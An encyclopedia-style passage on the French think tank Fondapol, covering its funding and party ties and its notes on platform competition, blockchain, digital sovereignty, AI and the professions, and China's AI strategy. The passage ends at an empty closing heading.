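# Fondapol's notes and studies on artificial intelligence and digital technology

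## The foundation and its work on digital technology

The Fondation pour l'innovation politique, or Fondapol, is a Paris think tank that publishes policy papers, which it calls notes, and opinion surveys on French and European affairs. It dates from 2004 and calls itself liberal, progressive and European. The notes carry their authors' names and are free online. Most cover elections, religion, public finance, energy or health. A smaller group covers digital technology, including factory robots, blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement without a central authority), competition between online services, artificial intelligence, and the largest American technology companies.

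### Origins and leadership

Jérôme Monod, who had earlier run the water company Lyonnaise des eaux, started the foundation while advising President Jacques Chirac. The UMP, then the main party of the French right, supported him and provided the first funding. In April 2004 the government of Jean-Pierre Raffarin recognised the foundation by decree as an institution of public interest (*reconnue d'utilité publique*), a legal status that brings tax advantages.

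Franck Debié ran the foundation for its first four years. Dominique Reynié, a professor of political science at Sciences Po in Paris, took over in October 2008, and the "liberal, progressive and European" label dates from his tenure. On Think Tanks' directory entry *A French think tank for European integration and free economy*, last updated in March 2025, still lists him as the foundation's head.

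It is debatable how far the foundation has moved away from the party. It has taken no party money since 2005, and On Think Tanks records no institutional affiliation. But the University of Pennsylvania's 2017 index ranked it 20th in the world among think tanks with a party affiliation. Reynié stood in the regional elections of December 2015, heading a joint list of the centrist UDI and Les Républicains (the renamed UMP). The list came third, with 21% in the second round. Reynié won a seat but lost it in May 2016, when the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that he had taken up residence in the region too late to be eligible. A director's candidacy does not prove that a party steers the publications. The foundation can probably be fairly described as centre-right, with no formal tie to a party.

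### Money

Fondapol is small. Its latest total budget on record is €1,332,000, for 2020, according to *Think tanks*, a critical study of ten leading French think tanks by Observatoire des multinationales, a group that monitors large companies. Nine of the ten disclose a budget, and Fondapol's is the lowest. The Institut Montaigne, a business-friendly rival, had €7.5 million in 2021.

Most of Fondapol's funding is public, as much as 79% in 2014 and 74% in 2017. The prime minister awards grants to think tanks from a central fund, which stood at €6.21 million in 2021, and has wide discretion over the recipients and amounts. Fondapol received €1.44 million for 2017 and around €300,000 less the following year, under Édouard Philippe. Companies and individuals provide the rest. The state indirectly pays part of this too, because a company can deduct 60% of its gift from its tax bill.

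The Observatoire des multinationales objects that businesses influence think tanks through donations, board seats and authorship, mainly by determining which questions are debated at all. It cites three examples from Fondapol. Philip Morris France paid for a 2021 study of the illicit cigarette trade. The then director of European affairs at the energy company Engie wrote the foundation's 2019 proposal on energy and climate. The honorary president of Safran, an aerospace and defence group, has sat on the foundation's supervisory board since 2004.

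The cigarette study is the clearest case, because smugglers undercut the product its sponsor sells. Neither this study nor the Engie paper is about digital technology, and the Observatoire des multinationales states that it is not making a general judgement on the quality of think tanks' work or the integrity of the people who do it. Fondapol's record on disclosure is mixed. It publishes its accounts late, but it joined the French register of lobbyists when the transparency authority asked it to, a request that the Institut Montaigne fought in court.

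The digital notes depend more on the French state, which many of them propose to reform.

### How a note comes about

A note usually has one to three authors and runs to about 50 pages. The authors come from several professions. Soudoplatoff, who wrote *L'intelligence artificielle* (2018), was an internet specialist who had co-founded three companies. Boscher, a student of public policy and management, and Pavie, a professor of innovation at the ESSEC business school, wrote *L'innovation à l'ère du bien commun* (innovation in the age of the common good, 2018). *La concurrence au défi du numérique* (2016), on competition in the digital economy, is by Schwerer, an economist at the consultancy Asterès. Henri Verdier, a civil servant, was running the state's digital directorate when he co-signed a note in January 2017.

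Some of these people have closer ties to the foundation than their professions suggest. Robin Rivaton, who wrote on robots, and Xavier Quérat-Hément, who joined Soudoplatoff in a 2013 note on cutting bureaucracy, have both sat on its scientific council. Laurence Parisot, a former head of the employers' federation Medef, chaired that council in 2018. The opening pages of the notes include her name but no procedure for reviewing individual texts, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly a given figure or forecast was checked.

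The foundation says little in its own voice in the notes. A standard page at the front presents it as an independent space for expertise, reflection and exchange, and in Schwerer's note it adds one line saying that it publishes the text as part of its work on digital technology. It puts its own name to the manifesto *12 idées pour 2012*, which it issued before that year's presidential election, the yearly collections of its work, and the large surveys that Reynié directs. A prediction in a note is therefore the author's. The foundation's decision to publish it is some indication of its views, but the foundation also publishes authors who disagree with each other.

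Fondapol publishes mainly on its website, fondapol.org, where everything is free. For several years the academic publisher Presses universitaires de France also printed an annual volume, *Innovation politique*, which reached 758 pages in 2016. The foundation releases the raw results of its surveys on a separate site, Data.fondapol. Two online magazines carry shorter pieces. *Trop Libre* has a section on the political and economic effects of digital technology, and *Anthropotechnie* covers the technical enhancement of human beings. Other websites also distribute copies of the foundation's work. An electronics-teaching website, for example, offers Soudoplatoff's note among its course materials on artificial intelligence.

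### Platforms, network effects and machine learning

Much of the argument in the notes rests on a small vocabulary.

A *platform* is a digital service that connects groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and sets the terms on which they deal. Airbnb, for example, owns none of the flats it lists. It connects hosts with guests, decides the order in which flats appear, takes a fee and rules on refunds. A platform is closer to the owner of a market square, who can change the rent or move a stall to the back, than to a shop competing with other shops.

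A *network effect* occurs when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app is worthless with one user, but once all your friends are on it, it is hard to leave, even for an app with better features. On a platform, the effect also works between groups, as when more hosts attract more guests and vice versa. A company can become very large this way without doing anything improper, which is why competition law, with its focus on misconduct and mergers, has been hard to apply to platforms.

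*Machine learning* means building a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Soudoplatoff illustrates the difference with a cash dispenser and a spam filter. The cash dispenser follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as reporting a wrong code and keeping the card after the third one. Nobody can write down every form that junk mail takes, so in the machine-learning approach engineers collect a large number of messages that people have already marked as junk or genuine. The program starts with a crude way of scoring messages, compares its scores with the human labels, and repeatedly adjusts the weight it gives to each word or feature to make fewer mistakes. It then applies those weights to new mail, though it still makes errors and occasionally sends a genuine message to the junk folder. The quality of the result depends heavily on the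 examples, which is one reason the notes on artificial intelligence put so much emphasis on who holds data.

### The notes, from 2010 onwards

In 2018 the foundation listed digital technology as one of its four priorities, alongside economic growth, ecology and values. The same list had appeared in Schwerer's note two years earlier. The foundation published less on the subject than this suggests. Of the 25 titles dated 2016 in the catalogue at the back of Boscher and Pavie's note, only two are about digital technology, while far more are about Islam, the Front National and regional elections.

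The earliest digital titles concern government. Robin Berjon's *Internet, politique et coproduction citoyenne* (September 2010) covers citizens' part in making policy online, and Thierry Weibel's *Administration 2.0* (January 2011) covers public services and the web. Jean-Pierre Corniou's *La transformation numérique au service de la croissance* (June 2011) ties digital change to growth. Rivaton's *Relancer notre industrie par les robots*, published in two parts in December 2012, argues for automating French factories. Soudoplatoff later drew on it to point out that France does leading research in robotics but lags in using robots. Jean Coldefy's *Numérique et mobilité* (April 2015) covers transport, and Idriss Aberkane's *Économie de la connaissance* (May 2015) discusses knowledge as the basis of an economy.

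Fondapol published on digital technology more often from 2016. *La blockchain, ou la confiance distribuée*, by Yves Caseau and Soudoplatoff, explained blockchain in June, and Schwerer's note on competition between platforms followed in July. In January 2017, Farid Gueham's *Vers la souveraineté numérique* dealt with digital sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to set and enforce its own choices over the data, networks and software it depends on. *Des startups d'État à l'État plateforme*, by Pierre Pezziardi and Verdier, came out the same month and proposed that the state should work more like a platform. As part of their evidence, they said that the public employment service handled only 7% of job vacancies. *Hôpital : libérer l'innovation*, by Christophe Marques and Nicolas Bouzou, covered medical technology in February 2017, and Gueham's *Le fact-checking*, published in July, covered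 checking claims as an answer to the crisis of information.

Fondapol published two notes on digital technology in February 2018. In one, Soudoplatoff presents artificial intelligence as expertise that everyone will be able to use. In the other, Boscher and Pavie ask innovators to serve the common good. The foundation published a note on China's artificial intelligence strategy later that year, and a study of the technology giants and their unspent cash towards the end of the year.

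Until about 2015, the papers mostly call for France to use more technology, faster, and blame cautious companies and slow administrations at home for holding it back. Later papers repeat this complaint, but from 2016 they also raise concerns about who owns the services that everyone has come to rely on, since the owners are mostly American.

### What "liberal" means in France

In French, a *libéral* wants free markets, wide personal freedom and a state with a limited set of tasks. This is nearly the opposite of an American liberal, who is on the left and wants the government to do more, and French left-wingers often use the word as a reproach. The foundation's *12 idées pour 2012* is liberal in the French sense. It called for lower taxes, more privatisation, a "golden rule" to restrain budgets, and the replacement of only one in two retiring civil servants. It also backed marriage and adoption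 for same-sex couples, which most of the UMP opposed.

Liberals can take more than one view of a company the size of Google. One is that a company that grew because customers chose it has earned its position, that officials are poor judges of fast-moving technology, and that high profits will attract rivals soon enough. Soudoplatoff is close to this view when he writes that overprotecting citizens from technological change only delays the moment when they must face it. But an equally old liberal objection to monopoly is that a market is free only as long as newcomers can enter it, and that a dominant company that sets the terms for its competitors has power much like a state's.

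The foundation has also given room to this second view. In November 2014 it published *La politique de concurrence : un atout pour notre industrie*, a defence of competition policy by Emmanuel Combe, then a vice-president of the French competition regulator. Boscher and Pavie praise the arrival of Direct Énergie and Poweo in the electricity market because it forced EDF, the old state monopoly, to change. They also describe deep flaws in "neoliberal" capitalism, where some people still live well off protected positions, though they blame rigid labour rules and high public spending too. Reynié, though a liberal, favoured more public power at the European level. In a 2017 article for *Le Figaro*, he argued that Europe needed its own sovereignty, partly to better resist the influence of the American technology giants.

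The two camps disagree mainly about how long a network effect can keep competitors out, which is more a question of fact than of principle. A liberal can wait if users will leave a dominant service for a better one. But if they stay because everybody else is there, waiting achieves nothing, and a regulator who opens the market is doing what liberals have always asked of competition law.

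## 2016 and 2017: competition between platforms, and blockchain

In *La concurrence au défi du numérique* (July 2016), Charles-Antoine Schwerer accepts that nearly every digital market ends up with one dominant company. But he expects users to leave, and thinks this dominance is fragile enough for competition authorities to handle with existing law. Schwerer worked at Asterès, whose founder, Nicolas Bouzou, had been writing for Fondapol since 2009 on public debt, the regions and health care.

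### Dominant but replaceable

Schwerer divides digital change into three waves. From about 2000, companies digitised content such as news, music and films. Then they digitised access to services, as Booking did for hotels and Uber for drivers. The third wave, just beginning in 2016, would put software into objects, so a customer might pay for a good night's sleep instead of a mattress. In the first two waves, one company usually took most of the market, because of network effects and because adding another song or video costs a platform almost nothing.

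Schwerer's main case is Google's search engine, which handled 90% of searches worldwide and 94% in France. In November 2014 the European Parliament had hinted at breaking the company up in a non-binding resolution. Schwerer replies that the market is still open to challengers. Anyone can write a search algorithm, and Microsoft's Bing, launched in 2009, had reached 21% in the United States. He admits that a start-up would lack the data to refine its algorithm, but Facebook, Amazon and Apple already have data, users and a brand.

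Schwerer also argues that Google dominates only the free side of its business, because advertisers would go elsewhere if it charged them too much. He cites figures showing that in 2014 Facebook earned $5.3 billion from targeted advertising in the United States, while Google earned $3.1 billion. These figures are weak evidence because the eMarketer article they come from is about display advertising, such as banners, and leaves out advertisements next to search results, which are Google's main business. Schwerer concedes in a footnote that rival sites often let a Google service, AdSense, choose their banners.

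Schwerer's best argument is that leading platforms have been displaced before. Myspace lost to Facebook, Lycos to Google, and MSN's messaging service to WhatsApp. In surveys by the bank Piper Jaffray, the share of American teenagers who regularly used Facebook fell from 76% to 45% between autumn 2014 and spring 2015. But Instagram, which he offers as an example of what smartphones made possible, had belonged to Facebook since 2012. Facebook also bought WhatsApp for $22 billion, or about $40 per monthly user, compared with $3 for Viber, a similar app. Schwerer himself explains that Facebook paid so much to get rid of a threat. A leader that can buy its challengers is much safer than he suggests, and none of his proposals deals with mergers.

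### What competition law can and cannot catch

Schwerer does not think the risk of collapse stops a dominant company from abusing its position. He wants authorities to look for abuses case by case, and he rejects general caps on prices or commissions. His model is the French competition authority's 2015 case against Booking, which had barred hotels from offering better prices or more rooms on other booking sites. He worries that advertisers may have no alternative to Google in sectors where a search leads straight to a purchase, possibly restaurants or airlines, and that Google could favour its own services in its results. He thinks publishing the algorithm would destroy the company's advantage, so he prefers the authorities' existing method of reading what Google's programmers write to each other.

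Schwerer added that no case of a platform favouring its own services had yet come to light. This was soon out of date, because in 2017 the European Commission fined Google for favouring its own shopping service. It fined Google twice more by 2019, bringing the total to more than €8 billion. Existing law was enough to punish the abuse, as he expected, but the Commission had been investigating it since 2010.

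Free services also make it harder to define a company's market, a difficulty he does not discuss. Regulators have to define the market before they can call a company dominant. A standard method is to imagine a lasting price rise of 5% and estimate how many customers would leave.

For example, a town's only cinema might sell 1,000 tickets at €10, each of which costs it €6 to provide, and so earn €4,000. If it raises the price to €10.50, it earns €4.50 a ticket. If 50 customers then leave, it earns €4,275. The increase is profitable, so regulators can treat cinema as a separate market with one dominant seller. If 200 leave for streaming services, it earns only €3,600, and regulators have to count streaming as part of the market.

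The same method does not work for a search engine that is free to use, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. No users leave, whether or not the company has good rivals, so regulators learn nothing. Charging one cent would not help either, since that is an infinite percentage increase. Regulators can apply the test to advertisers, who do pay. They can also ask whether users would tolerate a slightly worse service with more advertising, though there is no agreed way to measure a 5% decline in quality.

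Later French work took this kind of problem more seriously. In *Concurrence et structure du marché des plateformes numériques*, another Asterès paper, Bentata and Bouzou (2020) found that the usual criteria for market power, including size and market share, are insufficient for platforms. At the Banque de France, Guilloux-Nefussi, Haincourt and Jousselin argued in *What competition policy amid the booming digital economy?* that the economic principles of competition policy still hold but that authorities must adapt their tools. Policymakers moved further from Schwerer. According to *La concentration des marchés numériques* (2021), the reform plans on both sides of the Atlantic rested on the idea that high barriers to entry make the giants' positions impregnable, whereas he had assumed nearly the opposite.

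### Schwerer's proposals

Schwerer finds the rules least adequate where amateurs and the self-employed compete with ordinary companies. A plumber on TaskRabbit may have no diploma, and a BlaBlaCar driver need not take breaks. But he calls taxi drivers' complaints about the self-employed status of private-hire drivers unfounded, because compulsory levies took 32% of a self-employed private-hire driver's fare, against 25–32% for a taxi driver who owned the business.

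He proposes that the self-employed pay higher contributions in return for paid holidays, and that a law define in advance when someone working through a platform counts as independent. Platforms would report private individuals' earnings to the tax office, and companies would open part of their data to newcomers. Since a platform can book its profits abroad, the state would tax its use in France, measured by clicks, time spent or data collected. To spare non-profit projects, he would weight this tax by an economic indicator such as the capital a platform has raised. The data proposal would help competition most, because it addresses the one barrier he admits start-ups face in search.

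He also mentions a remedy that needs no regulator. If users could pay and guarantee their transactions through a blockchain, platforms would still introduce them to each other but would lose much of their central role. He refers here to a note that Fondapol had published a month earlier.

### Blockchain as "distributed trust"

In *La blockchain, ou la confiance distribuée*, Caseau and Soudoplatoff (2016) explain how strangers can do business without a *trusted third party*, an institution such as a bank or notary that both sides rely on. Caseau belonged to the Académie des technologies, a French learned society.

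They name three pillars of blockchain. One is asymmetric cryptography, which gives each user a private key and a matching public key. They illustrate it with a chest sent back and forth between a seller and a buyer, who each add and later remove a padlock, so neither has to hand over a key. Bitcoin, the digital currency for which the first blockchain was built, uses the keys mainly for signatures. Only the private key can sign a payment, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Another pillar is distribution. In March 2016, 7,420 computers held bitcoin's ledger.

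The last pillar is consensus. Caseau and Soudoplatoff explain it through the puzzle of the Byzantine generals, in which generals surrounding a city must attack together but can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. They write that before bitcoin the accepted view was that the generals needed a central authority. This is an exaggeration, because computer scientists published solutions in 1982 for a fixed group of known generals. Bitcoin's advance was to make agreement possible in a group that anyone can join under a pseudonym.

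A working blockchain also needs five ingredients:

- signed chains of records
- public and private keys
- a way of sharing files directly between users
- a large community that nobody can manipulate
- *proof of work*, a costly calculation that a computer must complete before it can add to the ledger.

### One payment through three blocks

Suppose that Anna has 5 coins and pays Bruno 3 of them. This example is invented but follows bitcoin's steps. The ledger depends on a *hash*, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a small change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. The codes in this example have four characters instead of the real 64.

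| Block | What it records | Code of the previous block | Its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna receives 5 coins | none | 00a7 |
| 2 | Anna pays Bruno 3 coins | 00a7 | 003c |
| 3 | Bruno pays Chloé 1 coin | 003c | 00f1 |

Anna signs the payment with her private key and sends it to the network. Other computers check the signature, then search the ledger to make sure she has the coins and has not already spent them. OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, describes double spending as the obstacle the system has to overcome.

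Computers called miners then compete to add block 2. Each puts the payment, the code 00a7 and an arbitrary number into a draft block and calculates the block's code, changing the number until the code begins with two zeros. This takes about 256 attempts on average. Bitcoin requires many more zeros and adjusts the difficulty so that a block takes about ten minutes. The winner receives new coins, and everyone else can check the answer with a single calculation. Miners add block 3 the same way, copying block 2's code, 003c, into it.

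Now suppose Anna wants her money back and deletes the payment from block 2. Its code changes to, say, 9b42, which lacks the zeros and no longer matches the 003c in block 3. She has to redo the work for block 2 and then for block 3, while the honest miners are already adding blocks 4 and 5. To be sure of catching up, she needs more computing power than all of them combined. Caseau and Soudoplatoff put the threshold at half the computers in the network, but it depends on computing power rather than the number of machines.

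They acknowledge that Bitcoin could handle only about 6.6 transactions a second, and that a few Chinese operators already had half of the mining power even though blockchain requires a community that nobody can manipulate. A small chain gives little protection because an outsider with enough machines can overwhelm it. Where people trust an institution, it can keep a signed, public ledger without proof of work, for far less money.

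They are less careful about how blockchain could be used. France was losing €32 billion a year in value-added tax (VAT), and they write that fraud would become impossible if every VAT transaction were on a blockchain. But a blockchain only protects a record after someone has entered it, so it would not stop a trader from entering a false invoice.

### Did distrust create the demand?

Caseau and Soudoplatoff argue that blockchain succeeded because it arrived during a crisis of trust. In 2016, they write, people had little faith in Google, Facebook, brands or governments and trusted mainly their families and communities. France relies on third parties such as judges, teachers and managers to maintain trust, but they cannot keep up as the number of dealings grows, and giving them more resources helps less and less. eBay had found another way by letting buyers and sellers rate each other, and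 blockchain would go further, with a record that everyone can audit.

The evidence for this is weak. They cite one French opinion survey for the decline in trust, and it does not show that distrustful people wanted blockchains. Most of the experimenters they list are banks, including BNP Paribas and Barclays, which wanted cheaper transactions and did not want to make themselves unnecessary.

In *Les enjeux des blockchains*, a report for the government's policy-planning body France Stratégie, Toledano and Janin (2018) also mention distrust of institutions, along with the hope of efficiency and immense speculative interest in cryptocurrencies. In an annex, Clément Gasull traces bitcoin's ideas to activists of the 1990s who wanted money beyond the reach of governments. Distrust is probably a better explanation for why a small group invented the technology than for why so many others adopted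 it.

### The land registry of Gondwana

Manas and Bosc-Haddad (2017) replied to the Fondapol note in *La (ou les) blockchain(s), une réponse technologique à la crise de confiance*, published in August 2017 in *Réalités industrielles*, a journal in the Annales des Mines series. They imagine a corrupt country, Gondwana, whose founding president has just left and which needs a land registry. Enthusiasts would give it a "wiki-registry" that meets Caseau and Soudoplatoff's five criteria, certified by computer users around the world without any state administration. Manas and Bosc-Haddad expect an expensive failure, because they consider trust that rests on algorithms without social or legal support illusory.

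They compare blockchain with banknotes. No printing technique has ever stopped forgers, but forgery stays at a tolerable level because the law punishes it and the police pursue it. If a hacker breaks a blockchain, nobody is responsible for putting things right. In June 2016, the month of the Fondapol note, an attacker drained about a third of the funds of The DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of the network then agreed to change the ledger so that investors could recover their money, a political decision of the kind the technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

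The example is a little unfair to Caseau and Soudoplatoff. They mention Honduras's trial of a blockchain land registry with approval, but they also write that a registry needs only the cheaper kind of ledger, which has a trusted keeper and no proof of work. Manas and Bosc-Haddad want much the same thing, an open, signed register whose keepers are legally accountable. The two pairs disagree about what to do when nobody trusts the keeper. Caseau and Soudoplatoff would do without one, and they liken limiting the internet to trying to stop the rain. Manas and Bosc-Haddad would reform the institution, and they see the refusal of all third parties as a somewhat populist ideology.

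Manas and Bosc-Haddad have the better case on land. Someone has to decide who owned each plot before it is first recorded on a blockchain, and to evict squatters afterwards. A bitcoin, by contrast, exists only in the ledger, so whoever controls the entry has the coin. The less an asset resembles a bitcoin in this respect, the more a blockchain needs courts and officials.

This has mostly proved right. Toledano and Janin found few working uses in 2018, and no major one for the general public. The Académie des technologies' *La blockchain* (2024) still lists the absence of a trusted third party among the technology's four pillars, but also covers the fundamental limits of distributed systems. In 2025 and 2026 the main uses are financial. People hold bitcoin as an investment and make payments in stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Stablecoins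 run on blockchains, but their holders have to trust the issuer, and in July 2025 the United States passed a law to regulate issuers. This is close to the hybrid that Manas and Bosc-Haddad predicted.

Their article is a clear sign that specialists read the Fondapol note. The long bibliography of Parliament's 2018 report on blockchains, published by the Sénat, includes the France Stratégie report but not the Fondapol note.

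### Digital sovereignty

Caseau and Soudoplatoff were content to see the state lose some of its functions, whereas Farid Gueham's *Vers la souveraineté numérique* (January 2017) is about the powers it should keep. The English summary, *Digital Sovereignty*, begins with personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right under Article 8 of the EU's Charter. Gueham argues that a shifting balance of power was shaping the internet's rules day by day, and that countries urgently needed an international framework to define their respective sovereignties.

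Two French officials, Landais and Barnu (2019), later defined digital sovereignty more precisely in *Souveraineté numérique et sécurité nationale*. They divide it into protecting the state's traditional monopolies, being able to assess and act independently in cyberspace, and controlling the country's networks and communications. A country with competitive markets can still lack control of its networks and communications if the competing suppliers are all foreign. Schwerer's proposals would therefore achieve only part of what sovereignty requires.

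France's digital dependence does not seem to have fallen since. Institut Thomas More (2025), a think tank critical of President Macron's record, concluded that it had grown in the eight years after 2017. In May 2026, a parliamentary inquiry into this dependence heard evidence from the competition authority's chief investigator (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026).

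## 2018: AI as expertise for everyone, and China's AI strategy

Digital sovereignty comes up again briefly in the recommendations of Serge Soudoplatoff's February 2018 note on artificial intelligence for Fondapol, but the note is mainly about the professions. Soudoplatoff argues that AI will make expertise as plentiful as the internet made information, and that doctors, lawyers, notaries and bankers, who charge for scarce expertise, will have to change how they work or go out of business.

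### A broad definition

Soudoplatoff defines intelligence as the ability to draw inferences from stimuli, form abstractions, and create a language to name and connect them. He sees AI as an attempt to understand intelligence by writing computer programs. This definition describes a research aim, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether a product counts as AI. He accepts this, and sees a continuum from the cash dispenser to Facebook's face recognition. He also recalls a remark by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", that once something works it is no longer AI.

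His history begins with the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator from about 200 BC. By 1952 Alan Turing had a chess program that took half an hour over each move, and in 1956 a ten-week seminar at Dartmouth set out to define the field. Researchers then split into rival schools. Some interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, but the experts disliked giving away what they knew. The result could also depend on the order in which the computer applied the rules, and in the 1990s this could change a mobile phone bill by a few percent. Statisticians preferred to start from data and ignore how people reason. Others built neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn from examples.

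He says neural networks took off around 2011 because three things arrived almost together: a better design inspired by the visual cortex, cheap graphics processors made for video games, and large collections of labelled examples. One such collection, ImageNet, had 14 million labelled pictures by 2017. His dates are slightly off, as ImageNet appeared in 2009 and the contest result that convinced most researchers came in 2012, but he is right that none of the three would have been enough alone.

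### From scarce experts to plentiful expertise

To support the claim in his title, Soudoplatoff borrows a list of complaints about the professions from a 2015 book by Richard and Daniel Susskind. Experts cost too much for most people, use old methods, and discourage clients from solving their own problems. Their public image is getting worse, all but a small elite do poor work, and they avoid evaluation. He thinks AI systems resolve every complaint, since they are increasingly cheap and accessible, outperform many experts, and can be transparent. In his view, expertise therefore stops being scarce, experts lose the considerable profits that scarcity brought them, and only the best, who have learned to use the new tools, survive.

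His example of a company that already works this way is Lemonade, an American start-up that insures tenants for $5 a month and homeowners for $25. A customer gives a chatbot some details, and the program draws up a policy in 90 seconds. The company advertises that it pays claims in three minutes.

The argument has two weak points. A program can be transparent in principle, but the neural networks he relies on are among the hardest programs to inspect. He also writes that the main value lies in the training data, of which Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple hold enormous amounts. If so, the scarcity may just move from the experts to the owners of the data. He does discuss how open the systems are, and notes that anyone can connect to IBM's or Amazon's for little money, but he doesn't consider what would happen if those companies raised their prices.

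### Landing an A380

Soudoplatoff's most detailed example is the Airbus A380, which has a computer keyboard in front of the pilot. Before landing, the pilot enters the runway exit the plane should take. The computer works out the path, touchdown point and braking needed to reach it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the plane touches down at 252 km/h and must slow to 36 km/h before turning off. If the exit is 1,600 metres away, the plane must lose 1.5 metres per second of speed every second, which takes 40 seconds. If the exit is 1,000 metres away, it must lose 2.4 metres per second every second, which takes 25 seconds. The computer calculates the braking needed, corrects for conditions and applies the brakes. The airport can then fit in more landings without putting extra stress on the pilots.

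The pilot is still in command and can switch off any level of automation, because he also knows how to land by hand. But pilots, who once flew by physical sensation, are now engineers who supervise a complex system.

This is good evidence that automation can change a job without abolishing it, but much weaker evidence for the claim in the note's title. Engineers wrote the braking formulas, so the computer does not need to learn from examples, and the expertise is not accessible to all, since no passenger could land the plane. Lemonade's customers, however, do manage without a broker. Soudoplatoff never says which professionals are like pilots and which are like insurance brokers, although his forecast depends on this distinction.

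Medicine could be either. American radiologists carry out about 800 million examinations a year, which produce 60 billion images, far more than any doctor could study. Soudoplatoff adds that IBM's Watson had detected pneumonia better than doctors. But the headline of the *Wall Street Journal* article he cites for the figures suggests that robots may make radiologists' jobs easier, not redundant. He also writes that the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen below $100 by 2017, but it was closer to $1,000. He may have been thinking of 23andMe's $99 test, which reads only selected points of the genome.

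### Jobs, fears and recommendations

Soudoplatoff expects trouble for almost all intellectual professions, as well as for taxi and lorry drivers. He argues that the less thought and creativity a job requires, the easier it is to replace. His remedy, taken from the writer Laurent Alexandre, is to encourage creativity from early childhood. He doesn't estimate how many jobs will be affected or when.

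He is much less worried that machines will replace humanity. He agrees with the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia that theories of the "singularity", a point at which machines overtake human intelligence, are more like religious belief than science. He also argues that hostile robots would first have to eradicate everything biological, down to protozoa and amino acids. This is not convincing, because a machine could do people a great deal of harm without destroying all other life.

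He wrote the three recommendations with Fondapol's staff:

- France should invest massively in AI, starting with a fact-finding mission to compare what each country spends, and make private funding easier.
- The European Union should include a catch-up programme in its 2021–2027 budget, possibly to build shared data platforms, as part of European sovereignty.
- Europe should avoid overregulating data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from May 2018, might deprive European companies of data that American and Chinese companies could still collect.

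The last recommendation includes the claim that European companies would obviously leave if the law became too strict, but no example of one that had. A few pages earlier, Soudoplatoff dismisses five-year plans as useless when nobody knows next week's temperature. Yet the recommendations call for a seven-year programme and present China's plan for 2030 as the competition Europe must match. The contradiction may be due to the paper's joint authorship.

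### The Villani report

Soudoplatoff's note came out during the last weeks of a government mission on AI led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had set up the mission in September 2017, and Villani gave the government his report in March 2018. Villani had far more help than Soudoplatoff. Bareis and Katzenbach (2018) describe a team of officials and scientists from the government's digital advisory council and the computer science institute Inria, and a hearing of 400 experts. There is no evidence that either text influenced the other. Soudoplatoff calls for a narrower fact-finding mission, on investment, without mentioning that Villani's was under way.

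Villani gives the state a larger role than Soudoplatoff does. In its summary, the Mission Villani advises against spreading money thinly and chooses four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. It also suggests a single information desk to help potential buyers of AI define their needs and find suppliers. Soudoplatoff chooses no sectors and regards the administration mainly as an obstacle. He claims that senior officials long protected themselves by constantly changing the rules, which made software expensive to keep up to date. The French state pays for most health care and all of defence, so it has to choose technologies in those sectors, though a liberal may well doubt that officials can pick promising ones.

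Soudoplatoff and Villani differ more on employment. Soudoplatoff leaves professionals to rethink their own methods, which he admits will be painful. Villani also wants more room for creative skills, but his report (in English, AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*) also proposes new ways of funding vocational training that take account of "value transfers". For example, a company may cut jobs while its software supplier collects much of the gain and pays nothing towards retraining the people who lost them. A companion report on AI and work came out at the same time. Soudoplatoff's note offers no similar support to people already in work, such as a 50-year-old notary's clerk, who won't benefit from creativity lessons in nursery school.

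### Aifang Ma on China

Soudoplatoff treats China mostly as a reason to move quickly. Fondapol's other AI publication of 2018, by Aifang Ma, explains how China reached its position in AI. Ma, who also wrote *China as a Double Bind Regulatory State*, received a doctorate in political science from Sciences Po in 2022 and later taught at Peking University. Sciences Po's section of HAL, the French open archive, has an English abstract on the same subject, titled *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The entry has no date and no mention of Fondapol, so it may describe a translation of the note or a separate version. The claims discussed here come from the abstract.

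Ma dates the Chinese state's interest in AI to 2013. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economic directorate, listed later steps in 2017, and China's State Council has since taken another.

| Date | Chinese policy | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Guiding opinions on the internet of things | Orderly growth of connected devices |
| 2016 | 13th five-year plan | Big data and smart production among the priority projects for 2030 |
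| November 2016 | Plan for strategic emerging industries | Faster growth of an AI industry, and wider use of AI |
| July 2017 | National AI development plan | Catch up with other countries by 2020, lead the world by 2030 |
| 2025 | "AI+" initiative | Use of AI in almost every industry and part of society by 2035 |

Ma calls the public money behind these plans "colossal". The amount is hard to pin down, and writers at the time mixed up different figures. Soudoplatoff gives $22.15 billion for 2020 and $59.07 billion for 2025 as the economic weight of AI in China. *L'intelligence artificielle, un terrain de collaboration entre la France et la Chine* (Chalifour, 2018) gives almost the same sums as public investment. Soudoplatoff is right, because these are the 2017 plan's targets for the size of the core AI industry (150 billion and 400 billion yuan), not for state spending.

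Ma also credits the state with supporting the growth of national champions, above all Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which the French call the BATX. According to Fortune (2021), the government assigned autonomous driving to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent, and by 2019 the official team had grown to 15 companies. But Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that the technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, so the state seems to have backed companies that were already successful.

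Ma cites applications in health care, environmental protection, public security and defence as industrial results, and concludes that China was "taking precedence" over the United States. That was a bold conclusion even then, since Fabre (2018), in *China's digital transformation*, thought China was still trying to catch up in talent and in semiconductors, the chips that AI runs on.

Ma argues that solving China's "internal problems" matters as much as international leadership, but the abstract does not list these problems. She also asks Europeans and Americans to look for ways to cooperate with China and not to focus only on the repressive uses of AI. But one of her four applications is public security, where cooperation would be hard to separate from repression.

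### How the claims have held up

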